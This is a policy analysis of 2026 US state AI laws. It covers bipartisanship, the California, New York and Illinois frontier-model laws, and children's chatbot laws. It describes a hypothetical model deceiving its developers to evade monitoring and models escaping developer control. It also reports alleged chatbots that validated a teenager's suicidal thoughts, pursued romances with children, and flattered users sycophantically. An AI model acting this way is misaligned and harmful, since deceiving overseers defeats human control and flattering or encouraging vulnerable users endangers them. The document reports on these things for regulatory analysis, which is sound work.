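The calendar explains some of the drop. The four legislatures that did not meet could account for up to four of the ten missing states. In their report on 2025, Brennen and colleagues had also predicted that the midterm elections and shorter sessions in states such as North Carolina and Oregon might slow legislation. Federal pressure may also have had some effect.

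Most of the 21 states that had not enacted an AI law by 1 July had not decided against one. Ten were still in session. If the four states without a regular session are among the other 11, only seven legislatures had met, finished their work and enacted nothing on AI.

There is no final total for 2026 yet, because New York's governor has until the end of the year to act on bills. The NYU centre publishes its annual summary each December. States would need to enact 50 laws after 1 July to match the 2025 total of 159. They enacted 38 in the second half of 2025.

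California could supply many of them. According to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026), the state's legislature considered 96 AI bills, and fewer than half passed both chambers. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Governor Newsom acting on "a wave of tech bills" that month. Even if he had signed every AI bill that passed, California would have enacted fewer than 50. The total across all states will most likely be fairly close to that of 2025, either above or below it.

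Still, companies' legal duties can increase even when fewer states legislate, because new laws add to those already in force. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025), a law firm's tracker, listed more than 160 state AI laws in December 2025, and the April 2026 update, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), listed more than 200. FPF noted in February that most of the laws on its list for 2023 to 2025 were already in effect.

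A count of laws can also overstate how much states regulated, as Colorado shows. Its replacement for the 2024 AI Act added one law to the 2026 total but removed many of the old law's duties. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" that year of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people by automated systems. States were regulating more uses of AI, but they had largely given up on laws that each covered many uses.

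The growing range of subjects is the best evidence for CCIA's claim. CCIA's Megan Stokes accurately refers to "an increasingly broad range of proposals". Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that, early in the year, at least a dozen states were considering bills on each of five kinds of system: generative AI, chatbots, frontier models, automated decision-making and pricing algorithms.

Some of these bills became the first laws of their kind. Maryland banned "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses personal data to set an individual's price. California's No Robo Bosses Act requires a human to review a dismissal recommended by an AI system. CCIA's four types of bill include neither subject, so its summary makes the expansion look narrower than it was.

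The number of states with AI laws will probably rise in 2027 simply because all 50 legislatures hold regular sessions that year. Texas legislators had filed more than 30 AI bills by 20 November for a session that opens on 12 January. The last year in which every legislature met was 2025, so it will be a fairer baseline than 2026 for judging whether AI lawmaking is expanding.

### What "bipartisan" means

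CCIA does not define "bipartisan". The word could mean that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states pass AI laws, that Republicans and Democrats sponsor the same bills, that they vote for the same bills, or that they legislate separately on the same subjects. The evidence is stronger for some of these meanings than for others.

States run by either party pass AI laws. By 1 July 2026, 61 per cent of states with a Republican trifecta (control of the governorship and both chambers) had enacted at least one, as had 69 per cent of those with a Democratic trifecta, according to Babwah Brennen. Republicans held 23 trifectas and Democrats 16, so the percentages correspond to 14 states and 11. Three of the Republican trifectas, Texas, Montana and North Dakota, had no regular session. Excluding them raises the Republican share to 70 per cent, slightly above the Democratic share at that date.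 Laws California enacted in September then raised the Democratic share to at least 75 per cent.

These figures count states regardless of how many AI laws each enacted or how significant those laws were. A Republican state that sets up a task force counts the same as a Democratic state that regulates frontier models. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) found that legislators of both parties had introduced bills ranging from study committees to duties on developers, but described most enacted state AI laws as "not very substantive".

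Individual legislators' sponsorship of AI bills was less evenly split between the parties, at least in 2025. Gluck and colleagues found that Democrats introduced more than three-quarters of the AI bills in their survey, but Republicans introduced nearly 41 per cent of those that governors signed. By these figures, a Republican bill was roughly twice as likely to become law as a Democratic one. Few bills were signed, though, and the Republican share was closer to 75 per cent before California's governor signed that state's bills.

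The parties' bills also differed in content, with Republican bills often dealing with liability protections or the government's own use of AI, and Democratic bills tending to favour transparency and consumer protection. More legislators are therefore interested in legislating about AI than in restricting companies.

Shared sponsorship is the weakest evidence for CCIA's claim. Of the 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July 2026, only 31 per cent had sponsors from both parties, compared with 32 per cent in 2025. Only 7 per cent, which would be about eight laws, had primary sponsors (the legislators who lead a bill) from both parties, down from 11 per cent in 2025.

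A co-sponsor may do no more than add their name to a bill, sometimes after it has passed. The bill-tracking site LegiScan lists the sponsorship of Illinois's frontier-model bill as "Broadly Bipartisan" (*IL SB0315*, 2026). It also shows that a senator became a co-sponsor on 30 May, the day after the legislature passed the bill.

Floor votes can show much more agreement. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, according to Capitol News Illinois, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to The X Radio. Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats and 78 of the 118 House seats, so if the reported totals are right, at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives voted for the bill. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic helped by making the bill harder to present as an attack on the industry, although CCIA and TechNet objected.

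Colorado's Senate approved the replacement for the AI Act by 34 to 1. Both parties clearly supported that bill too, but it reduced what the existing law required of companies, so a lopsided vote doesn't always mean support for more regulation. These two bills were also unusually prominent, so the votes on them are a poor guide to how legislators voted on the year's other AI laws.

The clearest change in 2026 was that the parties increasingly legislated on the same subjects. Brennen and colleagues had reported "deepening partisanship" in state technology policy in 2025 and expected the divide to widen. On AI, it narrowed in at least some areas. In 2025, only California and New York, both Democratic trifectas, enacted laws on companion chatbots. In the first half of 2026, six Democratic and eight Republican trifectas enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar systems.

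Babwah Brennen saw a similar pattern in laws on AI and mental health, professional licensing and non-consensual intimate images. Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington both restricted health insurers' use of AI. Republican-led Nebraska and Democratic-led Connecticut both regulated the use of algorithms to adjust prices. For the first time, states led by each party also placed new restrictions or requirements on data centres. Babwah Brennen counts these measures separately from AI laws.

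So the parties mostly acted in parallel. Republican legislators in Nebraska and Democrats in Connecticut could reach similar conclusions without working together on a bill. For CCIA's members, that arguably matters more than joint sponsorship, because legislatures are less likely to drop the subject when party control changes.

### Where the parties still differ

Parties can agree to regulate a subject but disagree on the rules. Republican-supported chatbot bills, for example, were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight.

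The partisan split is wider on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with full frontier-model laws, are all Democratic trifectas. Connecticut, also a Democratic trifecta, enacted only one part of such a law, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan also list bills on catastrophic risk in three Republican-led states, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Each bill also included measures to protect children. None of the three states had enacted a frontier-model law by July.

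A list of enacted laws can understate Republican interest in regulating AI, as it does in Utah. Representative Doug Fiefia abandoned a broad bill on AI and children's safety under pressure from the industry and the White House, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator backed by Leading the Future, a political network funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president. He now plans to bring the bill back.

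Voters may be less divided than legislators. In July 2026, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support across both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test to hold developers accountable. The poll is evidence of bipartisan support for regulation, but not for state regulation. A voter who wants a federal agency might want Illinois to act in the meantime, or might prefer the single national approach that CCIA recommends.

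Jeremy Kudon, who runs an industry group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator, said legislators grew more interested in AI as polling became more negative or showed more support for regulation. He has little reason to exaggerate this. PYMNTS reported bipartisan worries about children, jobs, privacy and data centres. Legislators in both parties had similar reasons to act in an election year, which may be why they passed laws on the same subjects but seldom led bills together.

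## Whether the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois conflict

Frontier-model laws are a good test of CCIA's complaint about fragmentation, because three states have enacted full laws covering the same small group of companies. A developer doesn't have to break one of these laws to obey another. But developers must report much the same information to three state governments, sometimes by different deadlines, and from 2028 Illinois will also require the largest developers to pay for an annual audit.

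California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) came first, in 2025. New York enacted its RAISE Act later that year, but a 2026 bill, S 8828, replaced the original text with the current version. The law firm Morrison Foerster titled its alert on the change *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The House passed the Senate's text without amendment, according to LegiScan, so that text became law.

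### What the three laws share

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat most of California's definitions almost word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later training the developer adds. Whoever trains one is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

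The laws are about catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
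- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Most of what people complain about in AI falls well outside this definition, including a chatbot that encourages one teenager to hurt himself and a biased hiring tool.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the same ten topics in all three states, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

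Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though a false statement is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

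In all three states, the attorney general can seek the main civil penalties only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but none of the three acts sets a penalty for smaller developers that don't.

### Where they differ

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
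| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Disclosure statement and fee for large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
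| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces the main duties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Filing the disclosure statement is a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing one and paying a share of the cost of administering the law. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. Neither act makes registration depend on whether the model is safe, so the requirement is weaker than licensing.

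The laws also differ in wording. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Illinois requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format. New York exempts colleges and universities doing academic research on AI, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A developer could comply with all three laws on these points by writing one detailed framework and publishing its summaries in a machine-readable file.

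The whistleblower rules differ more. California and Illinois bar frontier developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the state's act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. California gives employees more help in court. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

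New York's act has no such section, although it does not affect employees' rights under other laws. Connecticut's SB 5, by contrast, may protect an employee who reports a danger, even though the state does not require the company to publish a safety framework. This is the clearest case of a worker's protection depending on the state, but it creates no conflict for the employer. A company that does not retaliate in any state and opens its internal reporting channel to all staff has little to adjust from state to state.

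### How the Illinois audit works

In Illinois, the duties to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028. The rest of the Act, including its rules on transparency reports, incident reports, disclosure statements and whistleblower protection, applies from 1 January 2027. Law firms' summaries differ on when the delayed duties start, but the statute is fairly clear.

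The delay to Illinois's framework duty will make little difference, because California has required a framework since January 2026 and New York will from January 2027. But Illinois can also penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and that provision has no delayed start, so the attorney general could arguably use it in 2027 against a company that broke a framework it had published for California.

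The audit works as follows:

1. A large frontier developer hires an independent auditor every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large if that is later.
2. The auditor must be competent to do the work and have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays, but the fee cannot depend on the result.
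3. The developer gives the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It may impose security measures, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises.
4. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and truthful statements. Section 10 also requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor checks that too.
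5. The auditor signs a report describing its methods, the developer's internal controls, and any material deviations with the reasons for them. It also recommends improvements where it finds deviations.
6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first published report may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

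The audit is closer to a financial audit than to a safety test. The auditor does not have to test the model or decide whether it is too dangerous to release. The Act also gives Illinois no power to stop a release because of a bad report. The Act covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection in other sections, so the auditor would look at them only as far as the company's framework deals with them.

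TechNet's objection that auditors would have to make subjective judgements is partly right. An auditor can look for the records if a developer has promised a particular test before every release, but has to decide what is "appropriate" if the developer has promised "appropriate" safeguards. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but names none for AI safety. Developers could solve much of this by writing precise frameworks, but precise promises are easier to break, so the audit gives a cautious company some reason to stay vague.

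Another weakness is that a developer can redact trade secrets and security details from the published report, and under the Act state officials who ask for the report also get the redacted version. The penalty for skipping the audit is at most $1 million the first time, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

The audit could still matter outside Illinois. A developer is likely to have one framework for the whole country, so the Illinois auditor will be checking the same document that California and New York require. Breaking that framework also violates those states' laws, and their attorneys general can read the published report. It may give them evidence that their own states have no procedure for collecting.

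### One incident in three states

Suppose a developer above both thresholds offers its model in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff find good evidence that a model they use for internal work has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring. The deception happened outside any test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. All three laws treat this as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report.

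The developer then has these deadlines:

- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- By 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, it must report to New York's office in the Department of Financial Services, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
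- By Tuesday 16 March, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

In an incident report, all three states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can write a single report and send it to all four offices by Thursday morning. If it learns more later, it can file an amended report in each state. One procedure is therefore enough, provided it uses the 72-hour deadline rather than California's longer one.

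The company needs to be careful about when each deadline starts to run. In California, it runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and in Illinois from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. New York's law refers to both a reasonable belief and a firm determination, and doesn't specify which controls. If an engineer already had strong evidence on the previous Friday morning, the New York and Illinois deadlines may have passed before the Monday meeting ended. The safe procedure is to count from the earliest reasonable belief.

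The incident may lead to other filings. A new assessment of the model's internal risks would go into the next quarterly summary for each state. If the company rewrites its framework in response, it has 30 days to publish and explain the change. If it releases a substantially modified model, it needs a new transparency report. It can largely reuse its work for these filings as well.

If thieves had copied the model's weights but nobody had been hurt, the theft alone would not trigger the duty to report, because all three definitions require death or bodily injury. The laws are consistent on this point, but it is hard to see why a state would want to wait for an injury before learning that someone had stolen a dangerous model.

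### Testing CCIA's objections

Under New York's current RAISE Act, a large developer faces the main penalties for its own conduct: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. California and Illinois penalise the same conduct, and Illinois also penalises failing to have an audit. CCIA's 2025 claim that the RAISE Act would make developers "liable for actions outside of their control" therefore does not fit the current law, though CCIA was writing about an earlier text that New York later repealed.

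If a criminal used a frontier model to attack a power station, for example, the developer would owe no penalty under these laws for the attack itself, but it could owe one for hiding the attack or for failing to take precautions it had promised. New York's act expressly leaves large developers free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

The objection is a little stronger if it concerns lawsuits under other laws. All three acts preserve existing rights to sue, so victims of the attack could sue for negligence and use the published framework to show what the company had promised. A developer might reasonably worry about that, but the right to sue would come from general law, and none of the three acts expands it.

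CCIA seems to have shifted its complaint to other states. Its December 2026 release describes the California and Illinois laws, then says that "other states" pursued proposals with broad liability for users' actions. Its objection to SB 315 was about the audits.

CCIA's claim that the laws focus on large firms is better supported. A company that trains a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under any of them. The revenue test could also miss a laboratory that raises billions of dollars and trains a very capable model before it sells much. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would address this by also counting research spending.

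CCIA has found a real limit of the laws, but the California Legislature accepted it knowingly. The legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It chose the thresholds partly to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier.

CCIA also points out that someone else can modify a model after its release, which the laws do little to address. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that adds a little training to another firm's frontier model seems to fall outside that definition. Illinois defines the term more loosely, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A lawyer could argue that under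 this wording the original developer's training run counts towards the total, so the company that modified the model would be covered.

The original developer may also have to report an incident involving a modified copy, if the copy still counts as one of "its" frontier models. This would be awkward for companies that let anyone download their models, since they may not know what users have done with them. But the deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or has reason to believe it happened, so a company with no reason to suspect an incident would not be late. The modification problem is a good reason to give some duties to the people who modify models, but not to exempt the companies that build them.

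### Patchwork or national standard

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, an alert from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), says that the Illinois law adds to "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the three states use the same core template, and sees "a common state-level regulatory model" emerging.

The texts mostly support Davis Wright Tremaine. The thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk and the ten framework topics match, and a company can meet the shortest deadline in every state. Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on public websites, so people in states without a frontier-model law can read them too. This is roughly what California intended. Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

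Of the three features that Davis Wright Tremaine lists as distinctive to the Illinois law, only the audit is new. The other two are stronger internal whistleblower channels and a ban on local regulation. California's law already has nearly the same whistleblower channel, and it also overrides local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. CCIA accuses both states of creating a patchwork of laws, though both have acted to prevent one among their own cities.

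Even where the three states impose identical duties, each could penalize a developer for the same failure. A developer that broke its own framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total. For a later violation, the combined maximum would be $7 million. The three attorneys general might also disagree about whether a model is "substantially modified" or a statement "materially false", and courts in one state do not have to follow courts in another.

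The laws could also diverge over time. New York's office can make rules and may add reporting or publication requirements. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. If the legislature accepted a new threshold, California would no longer match the states that copied it. A governor who wants to lead also has a reason to add provisions that other states lack. Pritzker called Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails" when he signed SB 315, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

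The three laws already differ on when a federal standard could replace state requirements. California and New York would let a developer follow a suitable federal standard instead of their own incident-reporting rules. Illinois would let a federal standard replace any duty in its Act that the standard covers, but only if the standard also requires independent audits. A federal rule without audits could therefore simplify reporting in California and New York while leaving developers' duties in Illinois unchanged. Under OpenAI's "reverse federalism", Congress would copy the state laws and then preempt them, which would remove the mismatch, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

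There is less agreement outside these three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of state bills with rules abroad, calls the consensus on frontier AI "imperfect" because states and countries still disagree on key definitions and scope. That is a fair warning about future laws, but the three that states have enacted share their main definitions.

Engine accepts that the frontier rules have converged, but argues that this should worry smaller companies because a standard written for the largest models still affects the startups that build on them. Any such effect would be indirect, through higher prices or stricter contract terms. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers in New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*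 (2026) explains. The effect on any one startup is probably small, because the rules cover few companies and those companies can spread the cost across many customers.

Massachusetts came closest to showing whether a fourth state would follow the template. Its bill S. 2630 reproduced California's text for frontier models, but the state does not appear to have enacted it. As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's tracker, which covers Massachusetts, listed no law there among the enacted restrictions on developers. The tracker does list a new Virginia law on independent verification organisations and the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, so Illinois is not the only state interested in outside checks.

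If Massachusetts had enacted the same text as California's law, developers would have had to notify another office and answer to another attorney general, but they would have had few other new duties. A state that set a different computing threshold, or required developers to get approval before releasing a model, would add far more to the patchwork that CCIA describes.

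## Whether chatbot laws protect children without overreaching

State chatbot laws affect many more companies than frontier-model laws, and they vary more from one another. Most require a company to tell users that they are talking to AI, to respond properly when someone mentions suicide, and to take extra care with children. They differ in which products they cover and how much a company must do to prevent harm. The evidence of dangerous conversations is strong enough to justify the basic duties. The main risk of overreach comes from the definitions, which can subject a homework helper to rules that legislators wrote for AI friends and romantic partners.

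### The harms lawmakers cite

California legislators named their newest chatbot law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The complaint over his death alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months, discouraged him from turning to his family and advised him on methods. According to a press release from Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), who co-wrote the law, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did.

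The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), lists eight cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence. One is the death of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personas. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about parents' reports that some bots with adult personas had pursued romances with children, and that one had told a child how to hide that they had stopped taking prescribed medication.

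These are mostly allegations, and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, co-authored the bill. A chat log can be proof of what a chatbot wrote to a child, but not of what the child would have done without the chatbot. It is also impossible to tell from a list of cases how common such harm is. About half of teenagers report using companion chatbots and 11 per cent use them daily, according to a Minnesota attorney general's report that the committee cites. Some teenagers who die by suicide will therefore have used one, even if chatbots have no effect on the suicide rate.

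Research on "sycophancy", the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them, suggests how a chatbot could make things worse. Developers tune models with human feedback, which can reward agreement over accuracy. In a 2026 study in *Science* that the committee quotes, Cheng and colleagues found that AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people's answers did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. Users also trusted such models more, so a company that wants frequent users has little commercial reason to fix the problem. But the study dealt with conflicts between people, and its findings may not apply to suicide.

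Psychiatrists have linked long chatbot sessions to delusions in some patients, but do not say that chatbots cause psychosis. The committee also reports benefits, such as comfort for people with little access to human help. This evidence supports rules about what a chatbot tells a suicidal child much better than it supports any particular limit on how long a child may use one.

### What the laws require

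Three lawyers, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared the companion chatbot laws that states had enacted by 1 September. Those of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The main duties are these:

- All 12 states require companies to tell users clearly that they are talking to AI. Some require one notice at the start, while others require reminders during long conversations.
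- Every state except New York and Rhode Island adds duties when the user is a minor. Companies must generally take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, emotional manipulation and features that reward constant use, and give parents some control.
- All 12 require a protocol for detecting when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm and referring that user to help. Several extend it to other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence against others.
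- Several bar chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. Colorado adds other licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys.

At least eight other state laws deal only with chatbots that offer mental health care or claim to. Nevada, Utah and Illinois enacted the first three, and Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont followed. The sponsor of Tennessee's law, Senator Page Walley, told a committee that only humans can act as qualified mental health professionals, though they may use AI in their work. Another senator, Bo Watson, objected that the words "develops or deploys" could cover the developer of the underlying system and stifle innovation, according to LexBlog. His objection is similar to CCIA's general complaint about broad drafting, and it has some force here because a developer may not know that a customer is presenting its model as a therapist.

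The 12 companion chatbot laws differ most in scope. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which describes nearly every modern chatbot. Most of the others cover only bots that have human-like features and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt business uses or other narrow functions, and in the five states with broad definitions, coverage depends heavily on how courts read those exemptions.

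Under most of the laws that protect minors, a company's duties depend on what it knew or had reason to know about the user's age. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable" methods. Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk that a user could reach features that can produce sexually explicit content.

Connecticut has the strictest test. A company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. In most other states, a company that took reasonable measures could defend itself even if the bot occasionally failed, but in Connecticut those measures might not be enough if the company could have foreseen the failure. Language models are hard to make completely predictable, so a strict reading of "capable" could keep most general-purpose chatbots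 away from children.

If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, Oregon requires the company to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot intervenes further. Tobey and colleagues found only one other law that refers even indirectly to clinical practice, Hawaii's, which requires "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal thoughts. But California's SB 243 uses the same phrase in its section on reporting.

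Oregon also lets individuals sue. Engine calls its law the first chatbot law with a private right of action, but SB 243 already had one. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), SB 243 lets an injured person recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

### Counting the laws, and a felony Tennessee did not create

The comparison covers 12 laws, ten from 2026 and two, California's and New York's, from 2025. Babwah Brennen counted 14 states for the first half of 2026 alone, but that count also included "similar systems", and laws on therapy chatbots could well account for the difference. The comparison also leaves out New Hampshire's 2025 chatbot law.

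States considered far more bills than they enacted. The Future of Privacy Forum later raised its count of chatbot bills for 2026 to nearly 126, in 37 states.

Tennessee legislators proposed making it a Class A felony to train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) warned in February that the bill, SB 1493, would cover core features of almost every major chatbot. Engine reports the felony as existing law, along with a right to sue for $150,000. If that were true, it would be the harshest chatbot law in the country and strong evidence for CCIA.

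The enacted version does not create a felony. According to the bill history on FastDemocracy, the House replaced the text on 23 April, and the bill the governor signed on 22 May only requires a state study of AI, with a report due by 31 January 2027. The Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), which will write the report, confirms this. In one research plan, TACIR (2026) says the bill "would have made it a felony" to train AI in certain ways. In another, TACIR (2026) describes its task as working out how the risks arise and how to reduce them.

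Legilist's bill-tracking page *SB 1493* could explain the mistake, because it still shows the summary of the original felony provision beside the status "enacted". Engine contrasts SB 1493 with another Tennessee bill, SB 1700, which it correctly describes as commissioning a study, but the state enacted both bills as studies.

### California's route to Adam's Law

California legislators passed two chatbot bills in 2025. SB 243 required companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI, maintain a suicide protocol, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions.

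The industry was divided over the two bills. CCIA had joined a letter against SB 243 but later supported it as the milder alternative, while TechNet kept opposing both, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. The chief executive of Headspace, which runs a mental health chatbot, said SB 243 struck a "reasonable balance", according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

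Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025 but vetoed AB 1064, saying it could unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, blamed industry lobbying in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Newsom's stated reason is more substantive, and the same concern now applies to Connecticut, whose law uses a test that closely resembles the one he rejected. If companies withdraw their chatbots from minors there after the law takes effect, his concern will have proved correct.

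Common Sense Media then worked with OpenAI on a ballot initiative, the Kids AI Safety Act. Engine expected it to qualify for the November 2026 ballot, but the sponsors halted it. Child-safety and civil society groups had objected to an AI company writing its own rules, and one of them, Children Now, said the measure "contained numerous loopholes". Legislators built on the initiative's framework in SB 1119, which they called Adam's Law.

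The bill passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with 12 other bills on children's online safety, Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The most controversial of those requires social media companies to remove "addictive" features for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. Another allows penalties of up to $1 million per child against large platforms for negligent harm, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

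The full text of Adam's Law is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must do the following, among other things:

- Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them.
- By default, limit a child to one hour in a single session and two hours a day, and switch off push notifications and the use of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.
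- Keep a protocol for responding to signs of suicide or self-harm.
- Take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, discouraging a child from confiding in an adult, and excessive flattery.

When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the statute requires the company to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. The company must also notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. Lecher reports that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, which is stricter than what the statute requires.

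CCIA and other trade groups opposed the July version unless legislators amended it, and the final text meets several of their objections. The July version required annual risk assessments and audits and allowed punitive damages. The final law ties risk assessments to new releases, requires audits every two years from 2029, and no longer allows punitive damages. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit before 2032.

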